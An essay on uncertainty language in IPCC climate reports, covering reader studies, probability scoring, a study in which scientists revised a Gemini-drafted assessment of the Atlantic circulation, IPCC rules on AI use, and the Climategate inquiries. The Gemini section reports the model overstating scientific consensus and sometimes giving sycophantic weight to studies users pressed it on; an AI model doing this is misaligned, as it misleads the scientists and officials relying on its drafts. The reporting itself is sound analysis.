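Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a much larger test that he and three colleagues published in 2014. It collected almost 11,000 valid responses across 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult the table, and the rest saw the numbers beside the words. In every country, people again read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news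 site SciDev.Net that 27% of readings were correct with the table and 40% with numbers in the text. The numbers also made readings in different languages more alike.

Surprisingly, 60% of readers answered incorrectly even though the answer was printed in front of them. Budescu told Verma and colleagues that some people may have let their own views of the climate affect their estimates, although they were instructed not to. If so, clearer wording can't remove all of the error.

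The IPCC's own authors also disagree about what the terms mean. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked experts working on the sixth round of reports what range of probabilities various combinations of terms conveyed. For "likely" with high confidence, only 50% of the experts' ranges fell within the official one. For "likely" with medium confidence, 18% did. The test was strict, since a range that fell partly outside the official one, such as 60 to 80%, counted as wrong.

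### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

One expert in that survey complained that uncertainty statements had "undermined the findings for the general public and media". Experiments give this worry limited support. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, one of them run on the BBC News website. People read facts about subjects such as global warming and immigration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw the statement regarded the facts as less certain, but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less. Most of that small loss of trust came when the uncertainty was in words rather than figures, which is another reason to print numbers.

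Lauren Howe and colleagues found in 2019 that trust in scientists depends on the kind of uncertainty they express. They showed predictions of sea-level rise to a representative sample of Americans. Giving both a best and a worst case increased trust compared with giving neither, but giving only a worst case did not. The increase disappeared when participants also read that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

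An honest assessment often has to make that last kind of admission. Leaving it out might win more trust, but that trust would be less warranted because readers would believe the stated range covered everything.

Budescu and colleagues note that some critics use the IPCC's stated uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings altogether.

### Overlapping scales and uneven use

Before 2010, the confidence and likelihood scales explicitly overlapped, since "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right. The InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC that year and criticized authors for giving high confidence to some statements with little evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues then removed the numbers from the confidence scale, but how the two scales relate is still unclear.

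In its 2013 report, for example, the IPCC called it likely, with high confidence, that climate sensitivity was between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and very unlikely, with medium confidence, that it was above 6°C. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so the probability of a value outside the first range is at most 34%. A reader can therefore deduce, with high confidence, that the probability of a value above 6°C is at most 34%. The report thus implies two different probability ranges for that outcome, each with its own level of confidence.

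The two statements are compatible if confidence applies to the probability range rather than to the outcome. The evidence might strongly support "less than a third" and only moderately support "less than a tenth". Kause and colleagues discuss this proposal, which lets authors state higher confidence by giving a wider range. But the experts in their survey gave wider ranges, closer to 50%, when a likelihood term came with medium rather than high confidence. They seem to have let doubts about the evidence change the probability.

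IPCC authors sometimes deliberately state a lower likelihood than the model runs alone would suggest. In 2013, they called the range of future temperatures that covered the middle 90% of model runs "likely" rather than "very likely", to allow for errors that the models might share. That was sensible, given how much models have in common, but a reader who sees only the word "likely" can't tell whether the authors have made such an allowance. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the likelihoods have no single meaning, since they are neither all frequencies, such as the share of model runs with a given result, nor all degrees of belief.

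How often scientists follow the guidance also varies by field. In the survey by Kause and colleagues, 81% of physical scientists said they followed it always or very often, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers. Some social scientists objected that the scales suit physical quantities better than human choices. In the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms.

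The summaries for policymakers, which far more people read than the chapters, are also selective. Low-confidence findings are fairly common in the chapters of recent special reports but almost absent from the summaries. Authors said in interviews that space is short and that governments ask why they should hear about things nobody is sure of. This fits the guidance, which reserves low-confidence findings for matters of major concern. But a minister who reads only the summary will think the science is more settled than the chapters show.

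### Whether consensus makes the reports too cautious

Another objection is that the reports understate the danger. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) argue that the IPCC's openness about uncertainty makes its reporting conservative. Brysse and colleagues (2013) argue more broadly that scientists tend towards less alarming estimates because their profession values restraint. They call this "erring on the side of least drama" and point to effects of warming that IPCC reports had underestimated.

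Past projections of global temperature have been more mixed, with errors in both directions. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged some overestimates. Their argument is more convincing for effects such as Arctic sea ice loss, which most models have underestimated, than as a general rule.

Mastrandrea and colleagues tried to guard against excessive caution. They remind authors that a finding can be worded to avoid false alarms or to avoid missed dangers, and that each choice has a drawback. They also ask for information about unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. But the likelihood scale makes excessive caution hard to detect. "Likely" covers everything from 66 to 100%, so authors can use it for something they consider 97% probable without breaking any rule, even though readers will probably take it to mean about 70%.

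### Proposals for change

Budescu wants the IPCC to print a numerical range beside every term and to let authors narrow it when they know more. He would also redraw the ranges so that they match ordinary usage and don't overlap. He and colleagues derived new ranges from the American answers and tested them on the British and Australian ones. About 40% of readings matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Part of that gain is automatic, because the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider and therefore easier to match.

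Two IPCC authors told Verma and colleagues different things about the 2014 study. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need to change the current terms, since policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to them. The lack of objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood the terms. People usually assume that everyone reads such words as they do, so policymakers who misread them wouldn't know that they had anything to object to.

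A better argument for leaving the boundaries alone is that readers could not compare reports if "likely" meant one thing in 2021 and another in the next report. The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for its sixth round of reports partly for this reason. Printing numbers beside the words would not prevent such comparisons, and it has the strongest experimental support of all the proposals.

The seventh round is now under way. Members of a steering committee wrote the IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a workshop in February, and the panel has not endorsed it. The document suggests borrowing from GRADE, a system medical reviewers use to judge how certain a body of evidence is. They check whether the studies are biased, contradict one another or address the question directly, how precise they are, and whether unpublished results are missing. Using similar checks could make the IPCC's rating of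 "robust" evidence more consistent between chapters. *Background material* also rules out leaving confidence ratings to AI, partly because general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident.

### Scoring stated probabilities

None of these changes would show whether the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that statements given a 90% probability prove true about 90% of the time. Forecasters grade rain predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The same score works for any statement that proves true or false.

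Suppose that a forecaster gives ten statements a 90% chance each, and seven prove true. Each true statement scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is

(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25

A second forecaster, who gave all ten a 70% chance, scores

(7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21

A lower score is better, so the second forecaster was more accurate. The first scored 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% every time.

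When every statement gets the same probability p, and a fraction f of them prove true, the average score splits into two parts:

average score = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first part is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.04 for the first forecaster and zero for the second. The second part is 0.21 for both, because neither could tell the true statements from the false ones. A third forecaster who gave the seven true statements 90% and the three false ones 10% would score 0.01. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge of the subject. For example, a forecaster who always gives the long-run average chance of rain can be perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts are of little use.

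Ten statements are also too few for a firm verdict. Even if each really had a 90% chance of being true, and they were independent, seven or fewer would prove true about 7% of the time.

### Statements that never resolve

The IPCC has published thousands of statements with confidence or likelihood terms, but few are useful for such a test, because events won't show whether most of them are true or false. Some concern the distant past, such as whether the late twentieth century was warmer than any other 50-year period in 500 years. Others assume an emissions path that the world may not follow. Still others are too vague. The 2007 report called it very unlikely that the Atlantic's circulation would undergo a "large abrupt transition" this century, and Budescu and colleagues point out that people may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt.

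Statements that can be checked may take decades to resolve. In its 2013 report, the IPCC called it very unlikely (a less than 10% chance), with medium confidence, that the average temperature for 2016 to 2035 would be more than 1.5°C above the 1850 to 1900 baseline. The outcome will be known in 2036 and could be close, since 2024 alone was 1.47°C above that baseline. Even then, one result can't show whether the stated probability was correct, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

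Many IPCC statements also depend on the same quantities, such as climate sensitivity. If it is higher than scientists think, many of those statements will be wrong together. Under the formula for the effective number of models, 100 statements whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.3 would be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent tests. The calibration of the IPCC's likelihood terms is therefore largely unmeasured, and it may stay that way. The confidence levels can't be scored because they are not probabilities.

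AI systems have an advantage here because researchers can score a language model on thousands of questions with known answers, or on forecasts that resolve within months, such as the 568 that Spiro used. If 70% of the answers a model gives with 90% confidence prove true, users can read its 90% as 70%, and the developer can train the model to report 70% instead.

The correction's reliability depends on how closely the scored questions resemble the new one. Questions that resolve quickly tend to be short-term and precisely worded, and an AI system may do better on them than on a question about sea level in 2090. Nobody can measure the difference, because the answers for 2090 do not exist yet. For such a question, an AI system's "90%" is as untested as the IPCC's "very likely". The IPCC's authors, however, must publish a traceable account of their reasons, which other experts can examine and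 dispute.

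## A climate assessment drafted by Gemini and revised by 13 scientists

In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) tested how much a language model could help experts write an assessment like the IPCC's. Over five weeks in November and December 2025, 13 climate scientists wrote a short assessment with Gemini, Google's language model. Google DeepMind ran the study with several climate institutes. The scientists, including Zeke Hausfather and Reto Knutti, also co-authored the study.

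### Is the Atlantic circulation stable?

The team deliberately chose a difficult subject, the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). This system of currents carries warm, salty water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. It moves about 17 million cubic metres of water per second.

The salt helps keep the circulation going, because salty water is denser and sinks more readily when it cools. If meltwater from Greenland dilutes the surface water, less of it sinks and the current weakens. The current then brings less salt north, which weakens it further. Beyond some threshold, this feedback could shut the circulation down. Northern Europe would cool severely, and one comparison of models found that annual rainfall would fall by about 29% in the West African monsoon region and 19% in the Indian one.

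Scientists disagree about how close that threshold is, and even about whether the circulation has weakened over the past century. Instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004. They show a weakening of about 1 million cubic metres per second per decade, but the record is too short to separate a lasting trend from natural swings, so conclusions about the circulation are hard to verify for now.

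### From outline to report

The scientists worked in a shared text editor. They could type changes themselves, highlight a passage and tell Gemini how to revise it, or ask questions in a chat box. Gemini could search the web and about 1,660 papers the team had already collected on the circulation. Authors had to add a paper to a shared list of evidence before citing it.

Each of the three phases began with a text from Gemini, which the scientists then revised.

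| Phase | Gemini's text | Text after revision | Versions | Logged time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 798 words | 2,107 words | 16 | 5 h 17 min |
| Separate sections | 3,475 words, 26 references | 8,269 words, 79 references | 78 | 33 h 48 min |
| Full report | 7,787 words, 79 references | 7,918 words, 67 references | 10 | 7 h 28 min |

In total, the scientists produced 104 versions in about 46.5 hours. Most of those who estimated how long such a report would normally take said 100 to 200 hours. All 13 thought Gemini had made them faster. Seven said two to three times faster, and four said more than ten times. The time saved is uncertain because the scientists were guessing how long the work would have taken without Gemini, and the log excludes any time they spent reading outside the editor.

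### What the percentages measure

To measure Gemini's contribution, Buck and colleagues compared its draft of the report, from the start of the second phase, with the final version. They counted a draft sentence as retained if the final report had a sentence on the same theme:

retention = 123 / 131 = 93.9%

They counted a sentence in the final report as new if nothing in the draft matched its theme:

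intervention = (288 − 120) / 288 = 58.3%

In the first figure, a sentence counts as retained even if the scientists reversed its meaning. In one of the matched pairs, the revised sentence corrects a false claim in the draft. A draft that was wrong in every sentence could therefore score 100%, so the figure does not measure accuracy.

The second figure overstates what the scientists wrote themselves, because Gemini produced about 80% of the revisions on their instructions. Buck and colleagues also had Gemini estimate how much credit AI deserved for the content of the revisions. Its estimate was about 25%, which they note is hard to validate.

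Buck and colleagues published both the draft and the final report in full. Gemini's draft included a statement that it covered knowledge up to "late 2023/early 2024", although it cited papers from 2025. The scientists removed the date, added technical detail and toned down words such as "catastrophic". Some weak sourcing remained. Both versions cite a study of marine ecosystems for the finding that climate models project a weaker circulation.

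### The two corrections that mattered most

In the draft's conclusion, Gemini wrote that scientists had "achieved consensus that the AMOC is weakening" and that human influence was a significant cause. The scientists replaced this with a statement that the circulation "may have weakened" since the mid-twentieth century, and then set out the evidence against it. By the end, the report covered four ways of estimating past changes:

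- sea-surface temperatures suggest a weakening of about 15% since the mid-twentieth century;
- measurements of the water's properties since the 1930s suggest a decrease of 0.4 million cubic metres per second, with an uncertainty of 0.6 million, so there may have been no decrease at all;
- data on the density of deeper water show no overall decline from 1981 to 2016;
- estimates of the heat passing between the ocean and the air show no decline from 1963 to 2017.

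Gemini's draft had included only the first of these.

The other correction concerned a confidence rating. Gemini had assigned medium confidence to the claim that the circulation had weakened since pre-industrial times. In the final report, the scientists expressed low confidence in attributing a long-term decline "solely" to human activity. Buck and colleagues describe this as lowering the rating from medium to low, but the two ratings apply to different claims. The claim that humans alone caused a decline warrants less confidence than the claim that a decline happened. The final report doesn't rate the original claim, so a reader can't tell how far the scientists' confidence in it fell.

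Both problems had already passed one round of expert review. Gemini's first outline referred to a consensus on "ongoing AMOC weakening", and the scientists left that phrase in the outline they approved. The approved outline also gave medium confidence that the circulation had weakened, though all its ratings were marked as placeholders. When Gemini expanded the outline into a report, it extended the supposed consensus to include human influence on the weakening. The scientists corrected the text only after working through the evidence in detail.

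Buck and colleagues say that Gemini seemed to smooth over conflicts to present a unified story. But the draft described the dispute about a possible collapse at some length, including objections to the statistical warning signs that some researchers have found. The approved outline had called for evidence on both sides of that dispute, while for past weakening it referred to "agreement" between the different records. Gemini may have reported disagreement mainly where the outline called for it.

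The draft also relied heavily on a 2024 review article by the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, which it cited more than a dozen times and used as its only citation for the supposed consensus. The scientists added many other papers but still cited Rahmstorf's review more often than any other source.

### Why false agreement is the central danger

An IPCC confidence rating depends on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement. A draft that leaves out studies that contradict its conclusions overstates both, which raises the rating.

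Checking the references in Gemini's draft would not have revealed the missing heat measurements, because the draft did not cite the studies that reported them. Only someone who knew about those studies or searched for them separately could have noticed the omission.

The consequences could also last longer than those of a wrong number. If a government announces that scientists agree on a conclusion, and new measurements then contradict it, people may start to doubt other findings on which scientists really do agree.

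Al Khourdajie (2025) had warned of this problem in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*. A language model generates likely sequences of words, so it may present a majority view as a unanimous one. Gemini's draft fits that explanation, but the search may simply have failed to find or select the contrary papers. Giving Gemini those papers and asking for a new draft would help show which explanation is right, but Buck and colleagues report no such test.

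Telling the model to consider dissenting studies is only a partial remedy. When the scientists pressed Gemini to consider a conflicting study, it sometimes gave that study far more space than the evidence justified. Eight of the 13 scientists noticed this kind of sycophancy.

### Limits of the study

Buck and colleagues studied one group of scientists working on one topic, with no comparison group working without AI, so they can't show whether Gemini made the report better or worse. They also switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro Preview after the first phase. Other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly because the editor is a private prototype.

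A comparison group would also have helped show whether the draft narrowed the scientists' thinking. When asked, four agreed that it had, three disagreed and six were neutral. These answers are weak evidence, because people can't easily notice what they failed to consider. One scientist did object, telling co-authors that key findings were being stated too early in the text: "We should not be prejudging the findings we develop."

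Google was testing its own product, and the scientists who judged the report had helped write it. Even so, none of them considered it ready for peer review. Eight called it a solid foundation that needed minor polish, three were neutral, and two thought it needed a major overhaul.

The scientists were also cautious about trusting Gemini to represent uncertainty and conflicting evidence accurately. None said they trusted it completely, four mostly trusted it, five trusted it somewhat but checked it heavily, and four did not trust it at all. The errors they found justify that caution. An official who received the same draft would not have had a dozen colleagues who had led earlier assessments, and so would have been much less able to check it.

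Newer models may find more of the relevant evidence than the ones in this study, which are about a year old. The only way to know is to compare their drafts with experts' work in the same way.

### Can language models assign confidence levels?

All four confidence ratings in Gemini's draft matched placeholders in the outline that the scientists had approved. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a language model can choose such ratings itself.

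Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth tested this more directly in *ClimateX* (2023). They collected 8,094 statements from the IPCC's latest reports, each rated low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked language models to supply the hidden ratings for 300 of them. They tested newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025). The table combines results from both studies.

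| Who or what supplied the rating | Share matching the IPCC |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| Three people without climate expertise | 36% |
| GPT-4, with four examples (2023) | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 49% |
| A small model trained on the other IPCC statements | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search (2025) | 89% |

Without web search, the best result barely improved between 2023 and 2025. Most models also overrated statements that the IPCC had given low or medium confidence. When the researchers let a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reason for longer, it became more overconfident, and its accuracy fell beyond a modest amount of reasoning.

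Web search made a large difference, which Lacombe and colleagues attribute to better access to evidence. But the IPCC publishes its reports online and prints the rating right after each statement, so the search may simply have returned the answers.

Memory may have helped earlier models too. In the 2023 study, models were better at telling the ratings apart for statements from the only IPCC report published before GPT-3.5's training data ended. Lacombe and colleagues thought this strongly suggested recall, though they noted that the reports also cover different subjects.

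The test also differs from the work of IPCC authors, who study the evidence before they choose a rating, because the models without search saw only a sentence. A small model probably did better than Gemini by learning which subjects and phrases usually go with which rating, which is of little use for a new finding. A fairer test would give a model the papers behind a finding that the IPCC has not yet published, record the model's rating, and later compare it with the IPCC's. The seventh round of reports could be used for this.

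### What the IPCC allows

The IPCC needs help reading the climate change literature, which doubles in size roughly every five to six years. Al Khourdajie reports that the share of climate studies cited in IPCC reports has fallen from 60% in the first round to about 15% in the sixth, but notes that this may partly reflect a preference for better papers.

The IPCC's rules on AI are nevertheless strict. *Background material*, its workshop paper from February 2026, describes the rules for the special report on cities, the first report of the seventh round. Authors are fully responsible for their text. They may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising data if they document its use and check the results. They should not use it to write assessment text or summaries, draw scientific conclusions or develop figures.

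A seven-page table sorts uses of AI into permitted, permitted with caution, and prohibited. Every chapter team must submit a form declaring how it used AI, and the report's support staff check all submitted material for AI use and plagiarism.

The UN Environment Programme set similar rules for the latest edition of its *Global Environment Outlook*. Experts had to draft all the text themselves, get approval before using generative AI for anything, and disclose that use publicly. The programme also advised limiting recordings of its experts, in case someone used them to create convincing imitations.

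Both sets of rules would forbid the way the 13 scientists worked, since Gemini wrote the first draft and most of the revisions. But the rules would not necessarily prevent the draft's most serious error. That error may have occurred because the search missed papers, and the cities report permits such searches. If so, an author who wrote every word by hand but relied on the same search could have made it too.

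### The list of things AI cannot do

*Background material* also contains a list of seven things that AI cannot do:

- replace expert judgement of a study's quality;
- assess causes or resolve real scientific disagreements;
- understand context beyond its training data;
- assign confidence or likelihood ratings;
- deal with questions that depend on values;
- ensure that others can understand and check its work;
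- function without human direction.

The workshop paper, which the IPCC has not endorsed, attributes these limits to the basic design of AI systems and predicts that gradual improvement will not remove them.

The paper's claim about training data already looks too strong, because a model can read papers published after its training ended if someone supplies them or it can search for them. The paper gives the example of a model trained on literature from before 2020, which it says cannot assess something first observed in 2024. A lack of research on a region remains a problem, since neither method can provide studies that nobody has done.

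The claim about human direction is also outdated, since research agents now carry out whole studies. The paper says that AI cannot determine which questions an assessment should address, but Gemini proposed an outline for the circulation report, and 81 of its 82 sentences had a match in the version the scientists approved. This shows that Gemini can suggest sensible questions, but not whether it should choose them for an official assessment.

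There is less evidence on whether AI can judge study quality and weigh scientific disagreements. AI systems have improved fastest on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. It is harder to check a judgement about whether sea-surface temperatures or heat exchange are a better guide to the circulation's past. In the Gemini study, the scientists made that judgement, and nobody scored Gemini's own attempt. The claim that AI cannot make such judgements is therefore a prediction. So is the claim that it cannot assign confidence ratings, because the available tests are too weak to settle the question.

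Writing an assessment requires value judgements about which risks to emphasise and whose concerns to include. People can reasonably want to make those judgements themselves, however capable AI models become.

The concern about checking AI's work is well founded, because the same question can produce different answers and a company can withdraw a model before an assessment is finished. Human judgement is also partly hidden, but IPCC authors must answer every outside comment from the first formal draft onwards. The IPCC publishes the comments and answers, so readers can see how experts challenged that judgement. Buck and colleagues' editor logged 1,151 actions, including instructions to Gemini and messages between authors. A log like that could support a similar public record, although it would not explain why Gemini chose particular papers.

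### Agreement among governments

*Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Holly Jean Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) argues that the IPCC exists partly to create political agreement about the state of climate science. AI might be excellent at summarising the literature and still undermine that agreement.

The agreement comes from the way people produce the reports. Hundreds of researchers from different fields discuss the evidence over several years. Representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Because these governments have already accepted the scientific findings, they do not usually reopen them when they negotiate climate treaties. If a machine produced the text, a government that disliked a finding could say that its scientists and officials had no part in reaching it.

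Chatbots could also weaken the agreement because two officials who ask one about thawing permafrost may get slightly different answers, and would then no longer be working from the same text. Other groups could use AI to write rival reports from the same papers.

A ban on AI would also carry political risks. Holly Jean Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which researchers who were not native English speakers needed 91% more time to read papers in English and 51% more to write them. If the IPCC forbids tools that would help these researchers, it may seem to favour wealthy English-speaking countries. If the public comes to trust AI summaries more than human ones, an IPCC that refuses to use AI could also look outdated.

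These are thought experiments about possible futures and include no measurements of how governments would react. Holly Jean Buck and colleagues themselves warn the IPCC against basing decisions on guesses about public opinion. Their argument is also about acceptance, which differs from warranted trust because governments can agree on a mistaken finding.

Acceptance and reliability are connected, though, because some of the steps that win acceptance also expose errors. The 13 scientists had to agree on a text, and in doing so they found that the consensus described in Gemini's draft did not exist. An AI draft that shortened this discussion could make a report less acceptable and less reliable. The scientists in this study still had the discussion, but they knew they were testing the system and had reason to be critical.

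### The case for guided use

Al Khourdajie favours using AI to organise the literature while experts continue to judge it. In one established method, experts label a sample of papers as relevant or irrelevant. An algorithm trained on the sample sorts the rest, and the experts test it on labelled papers that were not used in training. Other programs group papers by subject or map where research is missing. Experts still write the synthesis and set the confidence levels.

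Al Khourdajie describes two roles for the IPCC. As a "producer", it would itself run tested AI tools on the literature. As an "assessor", it would evaluate other researchers' published AI-based analyses, as it does any other study. The second role fits its existing mandate more easily, but IPCC authors would have to learn to recognise faults in AI methods. He thinks clear rules are urgent because many scientists probably already use public AI tools without an agreed procedure.

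This approach is more practical than a ban and leaves the hardest judgements to people. Its weakness is that sorting the literature influences those judgements. If an algorithm discards the studies that found no decline in the Atlantic circulation, experts who read only the remaining studies may report, in good faith, a consensus that the full literature doesn't support.

The IPCC could test for this before relying on a tool. For each disputed question, experts could list important studies on every side and count how many the tool finds. They should count each side separately, because a tool that finds 95% of the papers overall could still miss most of those that disagree with the majority.

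## The stolen climate emails of 2009 and the rebuilding of the temperature record

Outsiders can check how scientists selected their evidence only if they can get that evidence. In the 2000s, critics complained that they could not get it from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU), a group of about 16 people at the University of East Anglia in England. CRU produces one of the main records of land temperature since 1850. In November 2009, a few weeks before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone copied more than a thousand emails from CRU's backup server and posted them online. Critics of climate science called the affair Climategate.

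The university set up an inquiry under Sir Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant. In *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) counted 1,073 main emails from March 1996 to November 2009. These were less than 0.3% of what the server held, and they presumed that someone had picked them to support a point of view.

### What "hide the decline" meant

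Phil Jones, CRU's director, wrote the most famous email in November 1999, while preparing a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. The graph showed Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past 1,000 years, most of which researchers had to estimate from tree rings, corals and ice cores. Jones wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline" in one of the series.

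"Mike" was the American climate scientist Michael Mann, who had published a similar reconstruction in the journal *Nature*. The decline was in temperatures estimated from the density of wood in certain trees, and these estimates stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. Many readers took it to be a fall in global temperature, which thermometers did not show. Jones cut the tree-based series off at 1960 and continued the line with thermometer readings. He told the inquiry that "trick" meant a good way of doing something.

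Russell and colleagues accepted that scientists may cut a series short or join two kinds of data. But they found the graph misleading because neither the picture nor its caption disclosed that Jones had done so. The omission mattered because tree-ring records that did not show recent warming might also fail to show warm periods in the Middle Ages. CRU's papers and the IPCC's 2007 report discussed this problem openly. The inquiry did not address the scientific question of whether researchers had allowed enough uncertainty for it.

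In other emails, scientists discussed boycotting a journal that had published a paper they thought very poor. The inquiry examined three alleged cases of interference with peer review and found no evidence for them. It also rejected the charge that CRU scientists had kept opposing work out of the IPCC's 2007 report, because they wrote their chapters with large teams and could not decide the wording alone.

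### Requests for data and code

The critics' best complaint was about access to data. In one email, Jones asked a critic why he should "make the data available" when the critic's aim was to find something wrong with it. That was a poor reason to withhold the data, because a checker is supposed to look for errors.

The dispute over CRU's list of weather stations shows how the resistance worked. CRU had listed all 3,276 stations behind the 1986 version of its temperature record. By 2006 the record used 4,138, but CRU had not published a list of the additions. In January 2007 the university logged a formal request for the full list and the raw data. It refused, saying the raw data were already public in other archives. The requester replied that this was like pointing at "two huge piles of data" without saying which stations CRU had used. The university released the list that October, after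 an appeal and a reminder.

Jones had also written in 2005 that he would rather delete the station file than hand it over under Britain's new Freedom of Information Act. In 2008 he asked Mann to delete emails about the IPCC report. Russell and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had destroyed material after a request for it, but they found clear encouragement to delete emails and a "consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". They blamed the university's managers as well as the scientists.

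On the more serious charge, they concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty as scientists are not in doubt". A House of Commons committee and a panel under Lord Oxburgh had already reported, and Pennsylvania State University investigated Mann. None of these inquiries upheld an allegation of fabrication.

Montford, in *Climategate Inquiries*, argued that the British inquiries were hurried and not independent enough, and that CRU could suggest which of its papers the Oxburgh panel should read. The university under investigation had itself commissioned the Russell inquiry, which formally interviewed only university staff and two IPCC review editors. The inquiry also gave up trying to examine the rest of the emails on the server because the work would have taken too long. A reader who distrusted the university therefore had some reason to distrust the inquiry's verdict on the scientists'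 honesty.

### Two days of programming

The inquiry's test of the temperature record did not depend on anyone's honesty. Critics had alleged that CRU withheld the raw data and adjusted them to create or exaggerate warming. Russell and colleagues tried to build the curve themselves, without any information from CRU:

1. They downloaded station measurements from two public archives in the United States.
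2. For each station, they calculated the normal temperature for each month, using at least ten years of good data between 1955 and 1995.
3. They subtracted the normal from each measurement. The result, called an anomaly, is how much warmer or cooler that month was than usual.
4. They divided the globe into boxes of 5 degrees of latitude by 5 degrees of longitude and averaged the anomalies in each box.
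5. They averaged the boxes for each year and smoothed the result over five years.

Averaging anomalies rather than temperatures prevents false trends when stations open or close. Suppose a valley station normally averages 15°C in July and a mountain station 5°C, for an average of 10°C. If the mountain station closes, the average temperature jumps to 15°C although nothing has warmed, while the average anomaly stays at zero.

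The program was a few hundred lines long and took less than two days to write. The team ran it on three datasets and compared the results with CRU's curve.

| Source of the curve | Stations in the data | Adjustments for problems such as station moves |
|---|---|---|
| CRU | 4,138 | CRU adjusted 298 stations |
| First US archive, raw | 7,280 | None |
| First US archive, adjusted | 4,771 | Made by the archive |
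| Second US archive | 4,646 | None |

All four curves agreed closely, so CRU's adjustments could not have created the warming. To fake the result, CRU would have had to corrupt the American archives as well, which anyone could have detected by comparing those archives with the records of national weather services.

This was better evidence than the interviews, because a critic who thought the panel biased could download the same data and repeat the work in two days. It also showed that outsiders could find out whether the land had warmed without the disputed station list, which they needed only to reproduce CRU's exact numbers.

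Russell and colleagues stated the test's limits. The curves came largely from the same thermometers, so their agreement showed that CRU had processed the measurements fairly, but not that the measurements were right. If growing cities had warmed the air around many stations, all four curves would have shared the error. The team also did not rebuild the 1,000-year reconstructions. The raw data for one disputed set of Siberian tree rings were hard to get until 2009, so readers could not easily see how few trees supplied the data for the most recent years.

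### A doubter builds his own record

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to test the thermometer measurements. Muller (2012), in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, wrote that problems in earlier studies had made him doubt "the very existence of global warming". He may have overstated how much his view had changed. Scientific American's *I Stick to Science* described him, early in the project, as already convinced that climate change was real and probably caused in part by humans. But he thought the temperature measurements were deeply flawed and that climate scientists had ignored outside critics.

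The project, Berkeley Earth, received $150,000 from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, according to the National Association of Scholars' *After Climate Research, Physicist Richard Muller Says "Call Me a Converted Skeptic"*. Charles Koch's fortune came partly from oil, and Koch money had also supported groups that attacked climate science. Any bias from this funding should have been against finding warming.

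Muller's team took the critics' objections one at a time:

- **Selection of stations.** Muller said that earlier groups had used fewer than 20% of the available stations. Rohde, in *The Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature Project*, reported using 36,000 sites, about five times as many as the largest previous collection.
- **Warming from cities.** Wickham, Rohde and colleagues (2013), in *Influence of Urban Heating on the Global Temperature Land Average*, used satellite data to separate rural sites from urban ones. The team got the same warming from rural sites alone.
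- **Poor stations.** The blogger Anthony Watts had shown that many American stations were badly placed, for example near buildings. As Muller explained in Carbon Brief's *The BEST is yet to come*, even the poor stations tracked changes in temperature accurately. A thermometer that always reads one degree too high still shows the right trend.
- **Adjustments by hand.** A computer program did all the adjusting. Where a record jumped suddenly, perhaps because the station had moved, the program cut it in two and treated the pieces as separate stations, so nobody had to decide how large a correction to make.

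The result matched the earlier records. Land temperature had risen by about 1.4°C in 250 years, including about 0.8°C in the most recent 50. The team posted its data and programs online.

In 2012 Muller went further and attributed essentially all of the warming to humans. He had compared the temperature curve with several others, including solar activity and world population, and found that carbon dioxide fitted best. This match is much weaker evidence for the cause of the warming than the temperature record is for the warming itself, because many things have risen since 1750 and two curves can rise together without one causing the other. Muller acknowledged that the match did not prove the cause. Physical theory and observations such as the cooling of the stratosphere are stronger evidence that humans caused the warming.

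### Who changed their minds

Muller did, and publicly, but Watts did not. He had visited the Berkeley team and helped it choose stations. Carbon Brief's *Sceptics make BEST u turn as study indicates warming* quotes his promise to accept the result "even if it proves my premise wrong". When the team released its first papers in October 2011, he dismissed them as "another rush to judgement" because they had not yet passed peer review, as quoted in thinc.blog's *Spinning and armwaving deniers decide how best to deny BEST* (2011). His objection to the timing was fair, but it did not identify an error, and it no longer applied once journals published the work.

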